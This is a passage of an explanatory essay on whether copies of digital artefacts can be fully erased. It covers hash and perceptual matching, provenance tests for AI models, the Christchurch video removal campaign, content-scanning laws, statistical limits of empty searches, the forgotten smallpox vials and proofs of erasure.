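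Blocking one site can also lead people to others that were already blocked. On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. Many regular users installed software to get round the block, which also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and other sites that had been blocked for years. Political scientists call this a gateway effect. Unlike the Streisand effect, it doesn't require anyone to become more interested in what the censor wants to hide, since these users just wanted to keep using Instagram. The block still reduced Instagram use overall, because many people didn't try to get round it. Its suddenness gave the others a reason to learn how to evade censorship, and they might well have given up Instagram quietly if access had been restricted gradually.

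Sometimes people copy material before it is removed. In early 2025, after the change of administration in the United States, federal agencies took down web pages and datasets on subjects such as public health and climate. Archivists, librarians and volunteers had expected removals and copied as much as they could. That February, the Library Innovation Lab at Harvard Law School released a copy of Data.gov, the federal government's data catalogue, covering more than 311,000 datasets that it had begun collecting in 2024. If an agency had deleted its own dataset after that, the copies held by Harvard or other volunteers would have remained.

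Copies made by people who rescue data may also last longer than most, because these people want the data to remain available and so are more likely to look after the files and store them in several places. The users of Digg wanted to make a point, and many will have forgotten the number within a month. A small group of archivists could therefore make an artefact harder to erase than a much larger crowd would.

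None of this shows that suppression usually backfires. The Streisand and AACS cases are famous because the attempts at suppression failed in public, whereas a host that deletes a file after a polite email gets no coverage. We therefore can't use well-known failures to estimate how often quiet requests work.

### Material that disappears by itself

A great deal of digital material disappears without any campaign to remove it. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 per cent of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. This is called *link rot*, and it happens when somebody deletes a page, moves it or lets the site lapse, so that links to it stop working. In the birth-death model, an ordinary page has a copying rate close to zero, and neglect determines its removal rate.

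Even institutions that exist to preserve material lose some of it. In *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, Macgregor and Davidson (2025) checked 3,751 online repositories, most of them run by universities and other research institutions to store papers and data, and found that 824 (22 per cent) were dead at their listed addresses. The share was 33 per cent for repositories covering a single discipline and 20 per cent for institutional ones. About 12,000 scholarly works referred to material at addresses that no longer worked.

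Material can survive after its web address stops working. Some repositories, which Macgregor and Davidson call "zombies", had reappeared at a new address, often with different software, without properly redirecting visitors from the old one. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores snapshots of web pages, had a snapshot for 680 of the 824 dead repositories. A snapshot of a repository's front page doesn't mean that the Archive saved every paper behind it, so the share of content that survives could be much lower.

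Losses on social media follow a similar pattern. In *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, Zubiaga (2017) tried in May 2016 to retrieve 147 million tweets he had collected about events between 2012 and 2016. He could still get 81.4 per cent of them. More of their contents survived, including 89.8 per cent of the web links and 86.8 per cent of the hashtags, because what was in a deleted tweet often also appeared in somebody else's.

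Even a few extra copies make material much more likely to survive when nobody is trying to remove it. If one copy has a 38 per cent chance of disappearing within ten years, ten independent copies have about a one in 16,000 chance of all disappearing. The real odds of loss are higher because copies often share a host or an owner, but duplication is why a forgotten web page can vanish while a mildly popular song does not.

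### Which conditions favour extinction?

An artefact is most likely to disappear if only a few people have it, whoever is trying to remove it can reach them all, and none of them wants it enough to make another copy. A confidential spreadsheet sent to three colleagues this morning may meet all these conditions. They could agree to delete it before anyone forwards it or a backup runs. By next week, there may be copies that none of the three knows about.

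Dangerous artefacts often fail the last condition, because whatever makes them dangerous also makes them useful to somebody. The artefacts that disappear unaided are mostly ones that nobody would have bothered to suppress. So although the web loses many pages to link rot, this is weak evidence that a campaign against a popular file would succeed. A large AI dataset that thousands of researchers have downloaded is especially hard to erase, and a later section describes what happened to several of these.

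If removal is slower than copying, it may be easier to reduce the copying than to speed up the removal. The probability that every copy will eventually disappear depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so halving the copying rate raises it as much as doubling the removal rate. Search engines can stop listing the file, and its maker can offer a safer version that meets most people's needs. Both steps give people fewer occasions to copy the file, though neither deletes existing copies.

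A removal campaign must also decide whether to go public. Contacting hosts privately is less likely to provoke widespread copying, but it will not reach holders the campaign cannot identify. A public appeal might persuade some of those people to delete their copies, but it would also tell everyone else that the artefact exists and that somebody badly wants it gone. The private approach is clearly better for an obscure file with a few known holders. Once the file is famous, secrecy gains very little, and the campaign may as well ask everyone.

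## How are copies searched for, and what do searches miss?

A campaign can delete only the copies that somebody finds. Finding one requires access to the drive or service that holds it and a way to recognise it among millions of other files. The *sensitivity* of a search is the probability that it finds a copy that is there.

### Exact copies

A searcher computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each file and looks it up in a list of hashes of the files she is looking for, because comparing whole files would take far too long. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Two different files are so unlikely to share all 256 bits that a match practically proves the files are identical. A hosting company can check for matches without anyone opening the files.

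Changing a single bit of the file, though, changes about half the bits of its hash, so the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. Encrypting the file, zipping it or adding a blank line therefore produces a version that the list won't match. Files often change this way without anyone trying to evade a search. Many messaging apps, for example, recompress pictures before sending them.

### Similar pictures

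A *perceptual hash* gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) explains that the hash should stay similar when a picture is rotated, cropped or saved in another file format, but differ for pictures that show different things. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft introduced in 2009, is the best-known example. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, shrinks a picture to a small grey grid, measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark in it, and records whether each measurement is above or below the median.

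To compare two pictures, the searcher counts the bits that differ between their hashes, a number known as the Hamming distance. She then has to choose the largest distance that still counts as a match. Suppose a hash has 64 bits, each bit of an edited copy has a 15 per cent chance of differing from the original, and each bit of an unrelated picture has a 50 per cent chance. If a service holds 1,000 edited copies among a billion unrelated pictures, the search will on average produce these results:

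| Largest distance that counts as a match | Edited copies found | Edited copies missed | Unrelated pictures matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 364 | 636 | fewer than 1 |
| 12 bits | 845 | 155 | about 230 |
| 16 bits | 988 | 12 | about 39,000 |

With a limit of 16 bits, the search misses very few copies, but only about one match in 40 is correct. Somebody has to check the matches or risk deleting innocent pictures.

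Real pictures are harder to tell apart than random strings of bits, because they resemble each other more. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested several methods on pictures altered in many ways. At a strict limit on false matches, PDQ recognised about half of the altered pictures, and 55 per cent when it also tried rotated and mirrored versions. An older 64-bit hash, pHash, recognised 37 per cent. At a stricter limit of one false match in 100 million comparisons, pHash was unusable, because different pictures had identical hashes more often than that.

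### Similar files, texts and sounds

Other similarity hashes work on files of any type. The program ssdeep cuts a file into pieces at points that depend on its contents and hashes each piece separately, so inserting a paragraph changes only the pieces around it. MinHash, a method for text, splits each document into overlapping runs of a few words and estimates what share of these runs two documents have in common. It misses a thorough paraphrase because few of the original runs survive.

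An embedding search can find many derivatives that a hash would miss, though it is harder to say exactly what the searcher has found. A neural network turns each item into a long list of numbers, giving items with similar content similar lists, and the searcher looks for the items whose lists are closest to that of the one she wants. In the 2026 benchmark, embeddings separated altered copies from unrelated pictures much more cleanly than hashes did. They were slightly more likely than hashes to confuse two different photographs of the same product, but even the worst embedding method did so in only 0.7 per cent of the difficult cases.

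### Descendants of an AI model

Changes to an AI model can prevent a file-hash search from finding it without making it any less dangerous. People fine-tune models by training them further on new data, or prune them by removing parts. Finding these derivatives requires a test of whether one model descends from another.

If she has both models' weights, she can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) assumes that two models have separate origins and calculates how unlikely the similarities between their weights would then be. The method confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B. It can also identify pruned models. A positive result does not by itself show that one model derives from the other, because both could derive from a third.

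Often the searcher can only query a suspect model, because whoever runs it keeps the weights private. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends varied prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of unrelated models. If the suspect's answers match the parent's significantly more often than they match those of any unrelated model, the suspect is probably a descendant. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, and the test relies on this, so heavier retraining would presumably make descent harder to detect.

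*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of a developer's training data to test whether a suspect model derives from the developer's model. Models tend to memorise later examples better than earlier ones. If the suspect model's memorisation follows the order of the developer's training run, it is unlikely to have been trained separately. The developer has to know the order of at least some of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, and the tests require either collecting a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models.

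*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tried to identify all of a model's ancestors from a list of candidates. Its benchmark drew on 455 models with up to three generations of ancestors. All of them had openly recorded origins and at most three billion parameters, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work on large models whose makers have tried to disguise their origins.

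These tests can confirm a suspicion about a model, but a searcher first has to learn that the model exists and get hold of it, or at least of its answers.

### Where a searcher can look

Crawlers search the open web by following links from known pages, so they miss pages that nobody links to and anything behind a password or paywall. The Irish Internet Hotline, which takes reports of illegal content, found that sites carrying child sexual abuse material moved behind paywalls in 2025. According to RTÉ's *Sites hosting child abuse material using paywalls to evade detection*, the hotline still removed 99.6 per cent of the abuse material reported to it. That figure covers only what people found and reported, so it could stay high even if most of the material were hidden.

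A hosting company can search its own storage much more thoroughly than an outsider can, because it can read every unencrypted file on its servers, including files with no public link. It can check new files as they arrive and rescan old ones whenever its list of files to look for grows. Outsiders usually can't do this, so a campaign to erase every copy needs the cooperation of every company that might hold one.

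File-sharing networks have an index but no central store to search. BitTorrent users download pieces of files from each other, and many find each other through a distributed hash table, the kind of network that Vanish used to scatter its keys. For each collection of files, the table lists the internet addresses of computers sharing it, under a hash of the files' names and contents. Anyone who knows the hash can look up the addresses.

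A searcher who doesn't know the label can collect labels by joining the network under many identities, much as Vanish's attackers did. In *Crawling BitTorrent DHTs for Fun and Profit* (2010), Wolchok and Halderman used one desktop computer to build a search engine covering more than a million torrents in under two hours. Over 16 days, they also tracked 7.9 million IP addresses downloading files.

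That coverage is impressive, but it includes only computers that are sharing at the time. If someone downloads a file and closes the program, her address soon drops out of the index, but her copy stays on her drive. Renaming or repackaging the files also gives them a new label, so a searcher who has only the old label will miss them.

### What stays out of sight

Cloud storage can be hard to search. If a customer encrypts a file before uploading it, the provider can see its size but can't check its contents against a list of known files. Splitting a file between several hosts also prevents a match, because no part has the same hash as the whole file. End-to-end encryption hides files sent in messages, since only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them.

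A remote search can't reach an unplugged drive. Somebody has to connect it, hand it over or search the place where it is kept, and the police can't get a warrant for a house they have no reason to suspect. Some self-copying programs are easier to locate because the machines they infect contact a server, but a photograph stored on an unplugged drive sends no signal. A search that finds nothing may therefore be very weak evidence that no copies remain.

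Private material can also become public with little warning. In 2026, two gunmen who killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego showed the attack on an encrypted Signal video call. According to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*, one viewer apparently pointed a second phone at the call so that somebody else could watch on Discord, and that person recorded it. A recording later appeared on public websites, including some that specialise in gore, and crawlers could not have found it before it was posted.

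### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. By then or soon afterwards, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Facebook removed the original within minutes of hearing from the police, when it had about 4,000 views, according to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019).

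Facebook hashed the original video of the attack so that its systems could recognise further uploads. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack, blocking more than 1.2 million of them, or about 80 per cent, at upload. It removed the other 300,000 or so after they had been posted. The share of all copies blocked at upload was lower if some were never detected.

Matching missed copies partly because people kept changing the video. Some edited it to defeat the matching. Others made it harder to recognise without meaning to, by filming a television or computer screen with a phone, recording their own screens or cutting the footage into news reports. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct variants, and a later count reported by Pacific Media Watch put the number of edited versions at 900. Facebook added an experimental audio matching system, which could recognise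 the soundtrack when the picture had changed too much to match.

Facebook had removed 4.5 million pieces of content related to the Christchurch attack by 30 September, 97 per cent of them before anyone reported them, according to RNZ's *Facebook reports removing millions of Christchurch mosque shooting posts* (2019). The 97 per cent is a share of the content removed, not of all the copies on Facebook, so it leaves out copies that both Facebook and its users missed.

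Facebook also shared hashes with other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an organisation that technology companies founded in 2017. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reported that Facebook had contributed more than 800 distinct videos to the shared database. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), a company that identifies terrorist material adds a hash to the database but does not share the file or any user data. Other companies can compare uploads with that hash, send any match to a human reviewer and then apply their own rules, so a match does not automatically lead to removal on their platforms.

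By the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes for roughly 408,000 distinct items, or nearly six hashes per item. Almost 91,000 of the hashes carried the Christchurch label. *Platform companies unveil details on extremist content* (Wright, 2019) describes a report that counted just over 1,000 unique Christchurch hashes in September 2019. The increase shows that companies kept adding hashes to the database long after the attack, but the number of variants may not have grown ninetyfold, because the two figures may use different methods of counting.

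Sharing hashes helps only where a service uses them. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, and fewer than two dozen services were using its hash database or preparing to. X, formerly Twitter and one of GIFCT's founders, left that year. Before leaving, X had told the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), an American organisation that monitors extremism, that mass-shooting videos the SPLC had reported did not break its rules. X removed them after receiving a request for comment. The SPLC's *Digital Threat Report* found at least 15,000 examples of material from the Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo attacks across more than 20 platforms, including over 12,000 postings of the Christchurch video in its first 24 hours.

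The New Zealand government is still dealing with the video. Christchurch-related material made up 54 per cent of the violent extremist content that people referred to its investigators in 2023 and 38 per cent in 2024, according to RNZ's *Suspected extremist content online increases 10 percent* (2025). The material still appeared in 2025, when platforms removed 92 per cent of the violent extremist content that investigators identified, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *92% of violent extremist content removed following DIA intervention, new report shows* (2026).

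People do much of this searching by hand. Ansell (2026), in *NZ Muslim volunteers scour web for extremist content*, describes a group of fewer than ten people who search social media and the dark web for threats to their own community. Voluntary organisations now refer more suspected material to the department than government agencies do. Since 2021, the Counter Extremism Project has reported more than 625 pieces of material from Christchurch and copycat attacks, found on 18 sites (*Highlighting CEP New Zealand Digital Violent Extremism Cooperation*). Some of those sites responded by blocking access from New Zealand, which keeps the video from people there but leaves the copy on the site.

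The campaign has probably kept most Facebook users from coming across the video, which was one of its main aims. But the video clearly still exists, even though governments and some of the world's largest companies have been trying to remove it for seven years.

### The Take It Down Act

US law now requires some searching. The Take It Down Act covers intimate pictures and videos published without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and has opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026).

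The subject of the image, or someone authorised to act for them, has to sign the request, help the platform locate the image, state in good faith that it is nonconsensual and give contact details. The law applies broadly to services that host material from users, including social media, messaging and gaming platforms. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* puts the maximum penalty at more than $53,000 per violation. Nobody yet knows how the FTC will count violations, and the total penalty would be far higher if each view of an image counted separately.

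The duty to search is also vague. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists the meaning of "reasonable efforts" as uncertain. A narrow reading of "identical" would cover only exact files, which a cryptographic hash can find with little computation. Someone could evade that search by cropping the picture. According to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*, the FTC encourages platforms to go further by using hashing to stop images from reappearing and, where appropriate, sharing the hashes with services such as StopNCII.org.

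Even under a generous reading, the law works one platform at a time. A victim has to find the image first, and may then have to send the same request to every service where it appears. The 48-hour deadline should still limit copying considerably, because it applies while an image may have only a few viewers.

### Scanning private messages and devices

A service can't check end-to-end encrypted messages because it can't read them. Under a proposed method called client-side scanning, software on the sender's phone would compare each picture with a list of hashes before encrypting it, and report any match.

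Child-protection organisations support stronger rules on detection because images of abuse can circulate for years, and the people in them may suffer again each time they are shared. If only the sender and recipient can see a known image, the service cannot stop it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, confirmed 311,610 reports in 2025 and added 317,101 new images and videos to its hash list, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

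Security researchers Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued against client-side scanning in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021). Offenders can alter an image until it no longer matches, or encrypt it before it reaches the app. Somebody could also send an innocent-looking picture made to trigger a false match. And once the software is on everyone's phone, a government can demand that the list of hashes to match include political material. Users couldn't easily detect this, because they can't inspect what the hashes represent.

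In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos on iPhones against known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. Within weeks, programmers had extracted the hash function from Apple's software and produced different pictures with the same hash. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

Scanning could still be useful despite evasion, because plenty of offenders are careless, but it would be least reliable against the people most determined to keep their copies. The concern about governments is harder to answer. The same software works on any list, so the limits have to come from law and supervision. Whether scanning is acceptable therefore depends largely on how far people trust those limits to last.

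In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to scan for abuse material, including in encrypted messages. Mondaq's *Chat Control* traces the European Union's negotiations since then. In November 2023, the European Parliament took the position that these orders should exclude end-to-end encrypted services. In October 2025, Denmark, which then chaired the talks between member states, proposed dropping mandatory orders and making the temporary permission for voluntary scanning permanent.

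That permission lapsed on 3 April 2026. Member states restored it on 23 July, and tportal's *'Kontrola chata'* reports that it now runs until 3 April 2028. The restored version exempts end-to-end encrypted messages. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that the restored version also rules out client-side scanning, which the earlier version had allowed.

The permanent law remains unsettled. A sixth round of talks at the end of September failed to resolve the dispute over private chats, as Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. Parliament wants to limit compulsory scanning to suspects and require a judge's approval, while the member states and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Ireland, which now chairs the member states' talks, has now proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary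 scheme, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, an article that the German site netzpolitik.org updated on 2 December 2026. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning again, and more than 600 scientists from 34 countries have written to the negotiators objecting to the plans. The talks are due to finish on 8 December, but agreement by then is far from certain.

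## When can anyone say that no copy is left?

If a campaign has removed every copy it found and its latest searches have found no more, its organisers can only infer that none is left. How far they can trust that inference depends on how much and how well they searched, and on how likely it was before those searches that a copy had survived.

### Inspecting a random sample

Suppose a campaign inspects 3,000 machines, chosen at random from 10 million that might hold a copy, and finds no copies. If a fraction *p* of all the machines hold a copy, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3,000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent, so the campaign can give 0.1 per cent as a 95 per cent upper limit. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this limit at about 3/*n* when something never happens in *n* cases.

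The campaign has inspected 3,000 machines and found no copies. The number of machines with copies could be zero, but the upper limit of 0.1 per cent still allows for 10,000.

Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects and how long they followed the patients. The same questions apply to an erasure campaign. If its inspections find only 80 per cent of the copies present, the 3,000 machines count as 2,400, and the limit rises to 12,500 machines with copies. Even a thorough inspection cannot rule out later downloads.

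A bigger sample helps, but finding the last few copies takes an enormous amount of work. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. That is much better evidence that there were none if 99 per cent of residents answered than if 10 per cent did. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten remaining copies, the campaign would need to inspect about 26 per cent of the machines. If only one copy remained, it would need to inspect 95 per cent of them, or 9.5 million. So sampling can show that copies are rare, but it can hardly ever show that there are none. Most surveys don't need to make that distinction, but it is what matters most when a single holder can post the file again.

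Nobody can draw a random sample of the world's drives, because owners would have to agree to an inspection and those with something to hide would refuse. If a tenth of owners refuse and all the copies are on their machines, inspectors will find no copies, no matter how many other machines they check.

### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. An erasure campaign can use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of copies from two searches, if it leaves the copies in place until both searches have finished.

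Suppose one search finds 200 copies and a second finds 150, of which 120 were also in the first. The second search therefore found 120 of the first search's 200 copies, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the other copies, its 150 are 60 per cent of the total, which must be 250. Together the searches found 230 different copies, so about 20 remain unfound. The estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of copies each search found and *m* is the number both found. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, and a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 7 to 32 unfound copies.

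The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a copy found by the first is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, some copies are easier to find than others, and both searches will tend to find the easy ones. Suppose there are 400 copies, 100 on public websites and 300 in private forums, and each search finds 90 per cent of the public copies and 30 per cent of the private ones. Each search finds 180 copies, and 108 of these are found by both. The formula then estimates that there are 300 copies in total and that 48 of them remain unseen, when the real number unseen is 148.

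The formula can also greatly overestimate the total if the two teams have few finds in common. This might happen if an organiser sent one team to search file-sharing networks and another to search cloud hosts, to avoid duplicating work. To get a useful estimate, the organiser has to pay both teams to cover the same ground without sharing leads, which is hard to justify when money is short.

Neither team can find a copy on an unplugged drive. If 1,000 such copies existed besides the original 250, both searches would return the same results and the estimate would still be 250. Capture-recapture can estimate how many copies a campaign has missed in the places it searches, but not how many exist in places that neither search can reach.

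### How much should an empty search change your mind?

Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine the result of a search with what the searcher believed beforehand. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that one copy remains, and her search has a sensitivity of 90 per cent. An empty result was certain if there was no copy and had a 10 per cent chance if there was one. Her belief that a copy remains should therefore fall to

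(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9 per cent.

A second empty search would lower the chance that a copy remains to about 1 per cent, if whatever made the first search miss the copy did not also affect the second. That is a large assumption, because running the same hash list over the same servers will miss the same encrypted file again.

Now suppose that, if there is a copy, there is a 20 per cent chance that it is somewhere no search reaches. Repeating the search then soon stops helping:

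| Empty searches so far | Belief that a copy remains, if searches can reach every copy | Belief that a copy remains, with a 20% chance that it is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 21.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16.7% |
| 10 | practically zero | 16.7% |

However many times she searches, her belief that a copy survives can't fall below 0.2/1.2, or about 17 per cent. To get it under 1 per cent, she would have to reduce the chance that a surviving copy is out of reach from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. So after the second search, she should spend her money on reaching new places, even if she can only search them badly.

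The 20 per cent and the 50 per cent she started with are both judgements, and both should be much higher for a file that has spread widely. If 5,000 people downloaded a file and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of having put it on a drive that is now in a drawer, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one such drive exists. Somebody who starts from that figure will still be nearly certain that a copy remains, however many web searches find nothing.

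Waiting can provide evidence about hidden copies, because owners sometimes plug in old drives and post what they find. If a hidden copy has a 5 per cent chance of surfacing each year, ten years without a sighting would reduce the 17 per cent to about 11 per cent, and thirty would reduce it to about 4 per cent. Waiting doesn't help with a copy whose owner means to keep it private for good.

### Smallpox

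The eradication of smallpox is probably the best test of a claim that something is gone worldwide. A frozen vial of the virus is very similar to a dormant digital copy, because it can sit unnoticed for decades and someone with the right equipment can grow more from it.

The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in October 1977. Before certifying a country, the World Health Organization (WHO) required at least two years without a known case, and enough surveillance during that time to have caught one. Independent commissions visited to check. Health workers searched from house to house in the countries most at risk and examined children's faces for recent pockmarks, and the WHO offered a reward to anyone who reported a real case. A global commission concluded in December 1979 that the disease was gone, and the WHO's member states accepted this in May 1980.

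Two years without a reported case was strong evidence that smallpox was gone, because the virus infected only humans, usually caused an obvious rash, and died out unless patients passed it on within a few weeks. At about three weeks per infection, an undetected outbreak would have had to go through some 35 rounds in two years. Even if health workers had only a 10 per cent chance of noticing each round, their chance of missing all 35 would have been 2.5 per cent. This calculation doesn't cover an outbreak in a region where nobody was looking, so the commissions also checked the surveillance itself, and nobody has caught smallpox naturally since.

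The same reasoning did not apply to laboratory freezers. In 1978, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. The WHO recommended that only two centres keep the virus, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and one in Russia. But the WHO relied largely on other laboratories to report their stocks and then destroy them or hand them over, and laboratories could not report vials they had forgotten.

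On 1 July 2014, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was clearing a cold room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Maryland before his laboratory moved. He opened some boxes that were not his and found a vial labelled "Variola", the name of the smallpox virus, according to the FDA's review of the discovery (2016). The 12 boxes held 327 vials. Four were labelled as variola and two as "Alastrim", a milder form of the disease. Bernard notes in *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel* that later tests confirmed the six as smallpox virus, and Relias Media describes it as live in the headline of *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH*.

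Judging by the labels, the vials were made between 1946 and 1964. The building dates from 1968, so somebody must have brought them there from elsewhere, but the FDA could not find out who or when. The scientist had shared the cold room with other laboratories since 1992 and remembered that it was not empty when he arrived.

Anyone could have found these vials by opening the boxes and reading the labels. But the FDA did not make a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, when the WHO declared smallpox eradicated, or in 2003, when a federal programme for controlling dangerous agents began. The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* quotes an expert panel's finding that neither agency had a policy making one person fully responsible for the cold room and its contents. A place can therefore go unsearched for decades, even while people walk in and out of it, because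 nobody has been assigned to search it.

In 1980 people could reasonably have believed that smallpox had stopped spreading, and that only two centres would have the virus once the other laboratories had given up their stocks. An enormous active search supported the first belief, which has held up. The second relied on laboratories' own accounts of what was in their freezers, and it was wrong for years without anyone knowing.

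After the discovery, the FDA searched all its storage areas, including those where it did not expect to find anything dangerous, and reported that it now had a full account. The search gave the FDA much better evidence than it had before, but it covered only one agency. Any other institution old enough to have handled smallpox could have a similar box.

The CDC destroyed the six vials on 24 February 2015, along with ten others, while WHO officials watched. The observers could be fairly confident about those vials, because making more virus takes a laboratory and some time. Watching someone delete a file gives less assurance, because they could have copied it a few seconds earlier.

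### Why can't a holder simply prove it?

A holder cannot prove through messages alone that he has deleted every copy of a file, so a campaign cannot rely on such proofs instead of searching. Suppose Alice asks Bob to delete a file and prove that he has done so. If Bob is dishonest, he can first copy the file to a second drive and put that drive in a cupboard, then delete the original and answer Alice's questions exactly as an honest Bob would. Alice receives the same messages either way, so she cannot determine from them whether he kept a copy.

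Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019) point out in *Proving Erasure* that a company storing other people's data cannot prove it kept no secret backup, because copying ordinary information leaves no mark on the original. The company can prove that it still has a file by correctly answering unpredictable questions about the contents, but a wrong answer or a claim to know nothing doesn't show that the file is gone.

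Bob can offer other evidence, such as a signed statement that exposes him to prosecution if he is lying, or an inspection of his office. These may well convince Alice, and in most business relationships they are enough. But the statement depends on Bob's fear of being caught, and the inspection is another search with its own sensitivity. If he gives her a drive to destroy, it may be a decoy, like the data cores that Dors destroyed, or only one of several copies.

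Two lines of research avoid the argument's conclusion by dropping one of its assumptions. The first covers cases where Bob has nowhere to store a second copy, and the second covers cases where he cannot make one.

### Filling a device's whole memory

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes ways to clear malicious software from small devices, such as wireless sensors, without visiting each one. In the simplest method, a trusted computer sends the sensor enough random data to fill its entire writable memory, and the sensor sends the same data back. Random data can't be compressed, so a sensor that returns all of it has no room left for anything else.

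Sending everything twice is slow, so Perito and Tsudik shortened the reply to a hash of the data that also requires a secret key. The last part of the random data serves as the key, so the sensor can't begin the calculation until that part arrives, and by then it must have stored everything that came before. With an ordinary hash, malicious software could do the calculation piece by piece as the data arrived, without storing it.

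Perito and Tsudik tried this on a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending the data took about 59 seconds, and the fastest version of the keyed hash took another 28. To save time, the sensor can hash only a random tenth of its memory blocks. If malicious software occupies 1 per cent of the blocks, their formula gives about a 99.4 per cent chance of catching it (they print 99.94, apparently by mistake). If it occupies a single block, the chance is only 10 per cent, so the problem with random samples also arises inside one device.

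The proof holds only if the trusted computer knows exactly how much memory the device has, nobody has altered the hardware, and the device gets no outside help during the test. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) point out that a device can easily defeat such a test if it can pass the work to another machine. Their methods allow for an outside helper if communication with it is relatively slow. The trusted computer sends a series of quick challenges and times the replies, and a device that has to ask its helper for the answers will reply late.

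*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven methods on three cheap microcontrollers, erasing between 2 and 8 kilobytes. With the best choice of hash function, erasing the largest amount each device could manage took between about one second and half a minute. The fastest method on the most powerful device took 1.3 seconds for 8 kilobytes, but it guarantees erasure of only one thirty-second of that memory. The three methods that can resist an outside helper used 71 timed challenges to guarantee that the device had erased 90 per cent of the memory, with at most a one in 1,000 chance that a cheat would succeed. The other 10 per cent of 8 kilobytes could hold about fifty copies of the AACS key.

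These methods are useful for cleaning a sensor, but they don't transfer well to a person with a laptop. Sending a terabyte of random data over a 100-megabit-a-second connection would take 22 hours, and Bob could defeat the test by buying another drive. Flash drives also contain spare memory, which would break the assumption about the size of the device's memory. Even a perfect result would cover only what is on the device at the time of the test. If Bob emailed the file to a friend last week, he could erase his laptop and pass, and the friend could still have a copy.

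### Quantum certified deletion

Quantum physics makes it possible to send information that the recipient can't copy. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be a single particle of light. The sender can write a 0 or a 1 into it in either of two ways, called bases. Measuring the qubit in the basis the sender used gives the right bit, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the original bit. A recipient who doesn't know the basis has no reliable way to copy the qubit before measuring it.

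Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, used this to design a form of encryption that works as follows:

1. Alice writes random bits into a series of qubits, choosing one of two bases at random for each. She uses the bits in the first basis to scramble her message and keeps the bits in the second basis as checks.
2. She sends Bob the qubits and the scrambled message, but keeps the key, which includes the list of bases.
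3. If Alice later wants Bob to read the message, she sends him the key. He measures the right qubits in the first basis and unscrambles it.
4. If she wants him to delete it instead, he measures every qubit in the second basis and sends her the results. She compares them with her check bits.

Bob's measurements in step 4 give the correct check bits, but they also randomise the qubits he would need to unscramble the message, so he can't read it even if he later learns the key. If he secretly measures everything in the first basis instead, he can read the message once he has the key, but he has to guess the check bits. With 20 check bits, he would guess them all correctly about once in a million attempts.

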